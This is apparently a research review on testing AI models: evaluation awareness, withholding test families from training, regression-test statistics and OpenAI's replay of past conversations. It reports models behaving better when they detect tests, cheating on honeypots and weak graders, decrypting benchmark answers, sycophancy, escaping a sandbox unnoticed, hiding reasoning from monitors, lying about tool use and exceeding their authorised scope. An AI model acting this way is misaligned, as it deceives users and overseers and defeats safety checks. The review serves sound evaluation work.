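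Training on test-like cases could encourage this. Honeypots tend to share recognisable features, such as an invented company, a convenient secret and an easy chance to do wrong. A model trained on thousands of them earns the same reward whether it learns not to blackmail people or learns only to behave well in stories of that kind.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* draws on that model's system card, which confirms that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. When Anthropic's researchers altered both models' internal activity to suppress the recognition of tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often, while Opus 4.5 changed little. This suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

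However, Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, even though its training left out the honeypots. Anthropic suspects that this came partly from training Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' requests, which is otherwise a useful habit. The comparison is also weakened because the two models differ in many ways besides the honeypots and because, as a commenter on the post points out, suppressing awareness may change other traits.

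It is now very common for models to recognize tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

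The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those cases. A low figure for a later model wouldn't be reassuring either, because such counts depend on what the model writes down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

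Whether knowing it is being tested changes a model's behaviour seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, though people usually fear the opposite. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was measuring. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

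A quick experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's.

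Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression is that it overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a few days, peralice calls it very tentative, and it doesn't show what caused the difference. Still, a developer would see this pattern if training had improved the honeypot score and left much of the fault in place.

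### Training on every test, or keeping some out

There is a reasonable case for training on every failed test. A developer that leaves a known failure unfixed is letting users run into it. Failures that took an expert weeks to find are too valuable to use only for measurement. Both Anthropic studies also found that variety in training helps a fix generalise, so holding any family of tests out of training may make the model slightly worse.

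The argument for keeping tests out of training is that a developer who trains on all of them can no longer tell whether the training worked. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* argues that developers who test with synthetic honeypots should not train on any. The risk is greater when AI agents do the training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage, because so much of the work is hard to supervise.

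For common faults, the second argument seems stronger to the extent that new cases are easy to produce. A language model can write thousands, and about 300 independent cases without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, so the developer loses little training data by setting that many aside. The choice is harder for a rare fault with only a handful of known examples. If the fault is also narrow, the developer should probably train on all of them and accept that it can't independently measure the result. If the fault is broad, fixing the model's behavior on those few examples would achieve little, so they are more useful as a warning.

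### How to divide the tests

Most developers need to train on some tests and keep others back for measurement. How they divide the tests matters more than how many they keep back, and splitting a suite at random, case by case, works poorly. The online shop's suite, for example, contains each request about private data in five languages. If the shop trains on a random half, about 94% of the cases in the other half will have a near copy in the training data that differs only in language, so a high score on them would be very little evidence that the training fixed the fault.

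Withholding whole families of cases from training is better. The shop could withhold every case in two of the languages, everything about phone numbers, or, best of all, a different situation, such as the spreadsheet. OpenAI did something similar when it withheld all agentic coding from GPT-5.6's training on GPT-Red's attacks. A good score on the withheld family is stronger evidence that training fixed the fault if that family differs more from the training data.

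The grader should differ too, or the model may pass the withheld cases by exploiting blind spots in the grader that it learned in training. Plaut (2026) used different graders in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, which trained four open models on tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools and can cause harm by acting carelessly. Half of the 144 tasks were for training and half for testing. Two language models served as graders, and each trained model was tested by the one that had not scored its training data.

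Plaut found that safety training made the models much safer, as judged by the other grader, and that 84% of the gain remained after a second round of training that rewarded only helpfulness. That is encouraging, because Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes would last through extensive further training. But the safer models were consistently less helpful, and Plaut split the tasks at random, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task. Two graders can also share a weakness, as Mahmoud and colleagues' did, so people still need to check a sample of the verdicts.

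Withheld tests become less useful over time and need replacing, partly because some leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of web research while taking it and decrypted the answers. Even a test that stays secret loses value each time a developer uses its score to choose between versions, for the same reason that the best of 150 scores is too high.

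A commenter on *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a set-up that slows this down. An AI agent could use one set of examples freely and submit solutions to be scored on a second, hidden set, while the commenter kept a third set out of the process altogether. A developer could save its third set for release decisions. To train on a withheld case that fails, the developer should move the case's whole family into the training data and replace it with a new family. The developer can still use the old cases to check whether a later change has broken something, but can no longer use them to show that the original fault is gone.

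The last check should be an audit that wasn't used in training or in choosing between versions, preferably run by people who didn't write the suite. Without such an audit, Kutasov and colleagues would have had little reason to doubt their test-like training. They still don't treat a clean audit as proof, and they say they can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take harmful actions of its own accord.

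Watching a model in use cannot replace this. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach), testers told models to try to escape while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models succeeded in under 15% of their attempts.

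Suppose the shop follows this advice. After training, its assistant passes 99% of the cases in the languages it trained on, 97% of those in the withheld languages and 70% of an outside auditor's cases. The shop has probably fixed the fault for questions that customers type in a chat, whatever the language. It hasn't fixed the problems the auditor found. Training on the auditor's cases would raise the 70%, but the shop couldn't tell from the new score whether it had fixed those problems.

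## Evidence from deployed models: regression tests and replayed conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

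OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests hadn't stopped the release. Results generally looked good on the stored tests of the model's behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the staff's vague warning and released the model.

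The warning may have been more specific than that. The technology news site The Decoder summarises a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it because users were returning more often. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but in both accounts people noticed a problem that the tests had missed.

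A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because A/B tests measure what users like, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. The A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened an older one that had limited sycophancy. Several other changes had looked beneficial on their own but may have made the problem worse together.

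OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

### How automated regression testing works

Once a developer knows about a fault such as sycophancy, it can test every later version for it. One test could show the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check that its verdict stays the same. Automated regression testing makes such checks routine:

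1. The developer freezes a test suite, including the graders and their instructions, and stores a checksum that will reveal any later edit.
2. It runs the current version on the suite and stores every reply and verdict as a baseline.
3. It reruns the suite whenever something changes. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, list the changes that matter: the underlying model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the surrounding code, and any tools or filters.
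4. It compares the old and new verdicts case by case, not just the two totals.
5. A release gate blocks the new version if the comparison breaks a stated rule.
6. When a fault gets through anyway, the developer adds it to the suite as a new case and runs the old version on that case too, so that the next comparison is complete.

Storing the replies as well as the verdicts lets the developer regrade the old replies if the grader has to change.

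Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a tool that automates most of this process for text classifiers. It tests a small sample of cases after each minor change and the whole suite before a release. When they tried it on four successive versions of a small language model, it flagged 16 of 81 comparisons as regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

In one of these regressions, retraining raised a model's accuracy on the original sentences from 46% to 73% but made it more sensitive to extra spaces, which should make no difference. The researchers inserted spaces into the 7,513 sentences that both versions had classified correctly. The old version gave consistent answers for 69% of them and the new one for only 45%. These were small classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to chatbots, but a chatbot's average score can hide the same kind of loss.

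The tool replaces its baseline each time it accepts a new version, so small drops can add up undetected. In the trial, it did not flag a drop of 4.8 percentage points. Five such drops in a row could lower the pass rate by 24 points without blocking a release. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

The comparison also needs more than one verdict per case. If a case used to pass ten runs out of ten and now passes six, its most common verdict is still a pass, so comparing only the most common verdicts would miss the drop. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) found 43 regressions that such a check had missed. The paper studied models that predict events in videos, and the change was in the testing software, so a developer should also rerun the suite after changing that software.

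### Telling a regression from chance

Suppose the online shop's suite has grown to 1,000 cases. With a new version of the assistant, 40 cases that used to pass now fail, and 25 that used to fail now pass. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 65 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √65, or about 8.1. The difference here is 15, so

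*z* = (40 − 25) / √65 = 1.86

Under McNemar's test, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.06). The test ignores the 935 cases whose verdict stayed the same, which makes it more sensitive than comparing totals. Comparing only the overall pass rates, which fell from 90% to 88.5%, would give *z* = 1.08 and *p* ≈ 0.28.

The calculation assumes that the cases change independently. If the 65 changes were really 13 requests that each changed in all five languages, the count would be eight against five, and *z* would be only 0.83.

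The shop would release this version under the usual 5% rule, but a *p* of 0.06 doesn't show that nothing got worse. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in the pass rate runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points, so the true loss could be twice the 1.5 points observed. Blocking only statistically significant drops also favours developers with small suites, because small suites rarely produce significant results. The shop would do better to decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, say two points, and release a version only if the whole interval is below that limit, which would rule this version out.

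Some of the 40 new failures may be due to chance rather than regressions. If 160 of the cases pass on 80% of runs with either version, chance will produce about 26 new failures and 26 new passes among them. To find the real regressions, the shop can rerun each case whose result changed, perhaps ten times with each version. It should count only the reruns, because it chose these cases by their original results.

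Ten runs per version may still be too few to show whether the new version is worse on a single case. Suppose the old version passes all ten and the new one passes seven. If the versions were equally reliable, all three failures would fall on the new version by chance about one time in ten. With five failures, the chance would be about one in 60.

### Setting the release gate

Muse and colleagues argue that one failing case says too little about a system built on a language model, while a total score says too little about which behaviour has changed. They favour an approach from earlier work, which divides the suite into groups of related cases and fails the new version if any group drops below its threshold. This makes false alarms more common. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

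1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A shop that followed this rule would block most of its harmless updates, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the gate.

The standard correction is to divide the 5% by the number of groups, so each group is tested at the 0.25% level. This brings the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the gate misses more real regressions. In a group of 50 cases where none newly pass, six new failures raise an alarm at the 5% level. At the 0.25% level it takes ten, so nine new failures would not block the release.

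Testing twice is often a better compromise. The shop keeps the 5% level, which flags about one harmless group per update on average, then retests only the flagged groups, preferably on new cases of the same kind. It blocks the release if a group fails both times. The overall chance of a false alarm is again about 5%, and a regression that each test would catch 90% of the time still has an 81% chance of blocking the release.

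Some rules set fixed thresholds instead of comparing the new version with the previous one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, give the example of a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format its output correctly every time and commit no security violations. Demanding perfection is reasonable when the harm is serious, but an assistant that handles each case correctly 99.9% of the time will fail at least one of 200 cases in 18% of test runs. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whether one failure blocks the release or only leads to a closer look. For the shop, a single confirmed leak of a customer's address should probably block the release.

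In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on how it reported its actions.

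OpenAI had mostly used results like these to track progress before the GPT-4o incident, so its promise to let them block a launch seems to have had some effect. But one blocked launch doesn't show how many bad versions still get released.

### Changes that users of a model discover

Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a harder problem, because the provider can change the model without telling them. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. Such a drop would break a product that ran the code automatically, even if GPT-4 had not become worse at programming, since one added line of explanation can stop a program from running. They also cite three bugs affecting Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16%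 of requests.

Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable, while structured data changed more from model to model. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and they took this as a sign of an unannounced change to the model. So few runs can't establish that, because an unchanged model can occasionally write a failing version by chance.

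Changes between named versions are easier to document. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked models to write a program from a prompt that included doctests, which are small worked examples in a Python function's documentation that also serve as tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. In Rust, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working programs but left out all 28 supplied tests, while Opus 4.6 kept them. Because the programs worked in every version, a score for correct code would not have shown the change in Opus, even though a team that relied on those tests would have lost them.

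Jacopin's study covers a single programming task, and some of the Opus results come from one run each. Other results from the study show the risk of relying on so little evidence. Mistral Medium kept all 28 Rust tests in each of 50 runs, although only 31 of the programs compiled. In a single run of a similar task with 22 tests, it omitted all of them.

Jacopin had set the models' randomness to zero, which should make every run the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave identical output each time, but Mistral Medium gave 50 different outputs in 50 runs. Opus 4.6 wrote six different programs in ten runs, and all six kept the 28 tests and passed them. A regression test that only compared the text would have flagged these harmless differences.

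*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that switching to a newer or cheaper model can make some aspects of the generated code worse. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the libraries and definitions its programs needed. Programs written by the cheaper GPT-4o-mini were up to 80% worse on running time than those written by GPT-4o. These are the largest differences the researchers found, not typical ones.

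Chishti and colleagues propose that companies set up their own release gates. Each company would write down what the model must do for its product, group its tests by type of risk, and adopt an update only if every group met its threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, makes a similar case for healthcare and clinical research, where a product that passed its checks may need a new assessment if an update changes its behaviour. Zhou treats instability under change as a separate risk, alongside factual errors and privacy.

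These are still proposals more than tested methods. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how many runs are enough. A company can block an update only if the provider keeps the old version available. If the provider changes the model without notice, the company's tests can reveal the change only after customers are already using it, so the company has to run them on a schedule as well as before each upgrade.

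### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All these suites depend on somebody having thought of the fault. OpenAI has tried to reduce this dependence by testing new models on conversations that users had with earlier ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information.
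2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its count as a forecast of the rate after release.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

Because the sample is random, researchers can use it to estimate how common a fault is, which they can't do directly with a collection of difficult prompts. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users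 who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well be more careful about what they discuss in the conversations that remain.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. Replay therefore avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness, at least for models like GPT-5.2.

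### How accurate the forecasts were

The main comparison was with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. OpenAI uses these prompts for system cards and launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 behaviours. There were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the Challenging Prompts.

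Extremism accounts for part of that gap. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on that topic, where none of the models had given an unsafe reply to the prompts, so the results couldn't show a change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before they looked at the outcomes, and the other nine are retrospective.

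For GPT-5.4, the researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance. The first was that replay would forecast rates better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. The data did not support this (*p* = 0.66). Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was slightly larger. The second hypothesis was that replay would forecast rates better than estimates from the hard prompts. It did so for six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as confirmed.

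Selected behaviours show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous model's rate | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
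| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replay almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can currently rely on the method. Most errors were much smaller, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models studied.

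Williams and colleagues say the hypothesis failed partly because many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate hard to beat. Replay did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. The explanation is fair, but a developer learns which behaviours have changed a lot only after release, so it can't tell beforehand where replay is likely to do better.

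The search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new. If the search never misses anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Calculator hacking is limited evidence that the search is this reliable, because it is a single, fairly common fault found in retrospect.

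The same graders produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates, so a good match shows that replay predicted how often the graders would flag failures. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier. But when real failures are this rare, false alarms can make up much of what graders flag, as they did in Moshood and colleagues' study of system cards.

### Conversations that use tools

Replay is hardest when a model uses tools. A search that the old model ran in January may return something different in March, and a coding agent may depend on files that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would solve this but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

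To see how much this mattered, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because what users asked had not changed, any difference between the results and the model's real behaviour had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

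For coding agents, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to pick the real session from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first, the second model picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it had been at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

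This is promising, but a test can fool a model without predicting its behaviour. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but did not report how those compared with its behaviour in use.

### Replay by outsiders

Only the developer has access to its users' recent conversations, so the researchers also tested what outsiders could do with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. Estimates from WildChat correctly showed which of two models would behave better on a given measure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates are too inaccurate to decide whether a model is safe, but an outside auditor could use them to check whether a developer's published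 rates are plausible. WildChat came from people using ChatGPT, so it may be less informative about other companies' models.

### What stored suites and replay miss

A frozen suite can only find faults that somebody has already written a test for. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's stored tests because none of them covered sycophancy. Replaying ordinary conversations would have given OpenAI a large sample in which to look for sycophancy, but a person or a program would still have had to recognise the flattery as a fault.

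Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay that finds no failures has the same limits as any other test that finds none. Because replay uses past conversations, it can't include what people will ask once a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

Replay also does not fully test a model against determined attackers. Old conversations contain some attacks, but people wrote them for the old model, and attackers who adapt to the new one can succeed where the old attacks fail. OpenAI presents replay as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.
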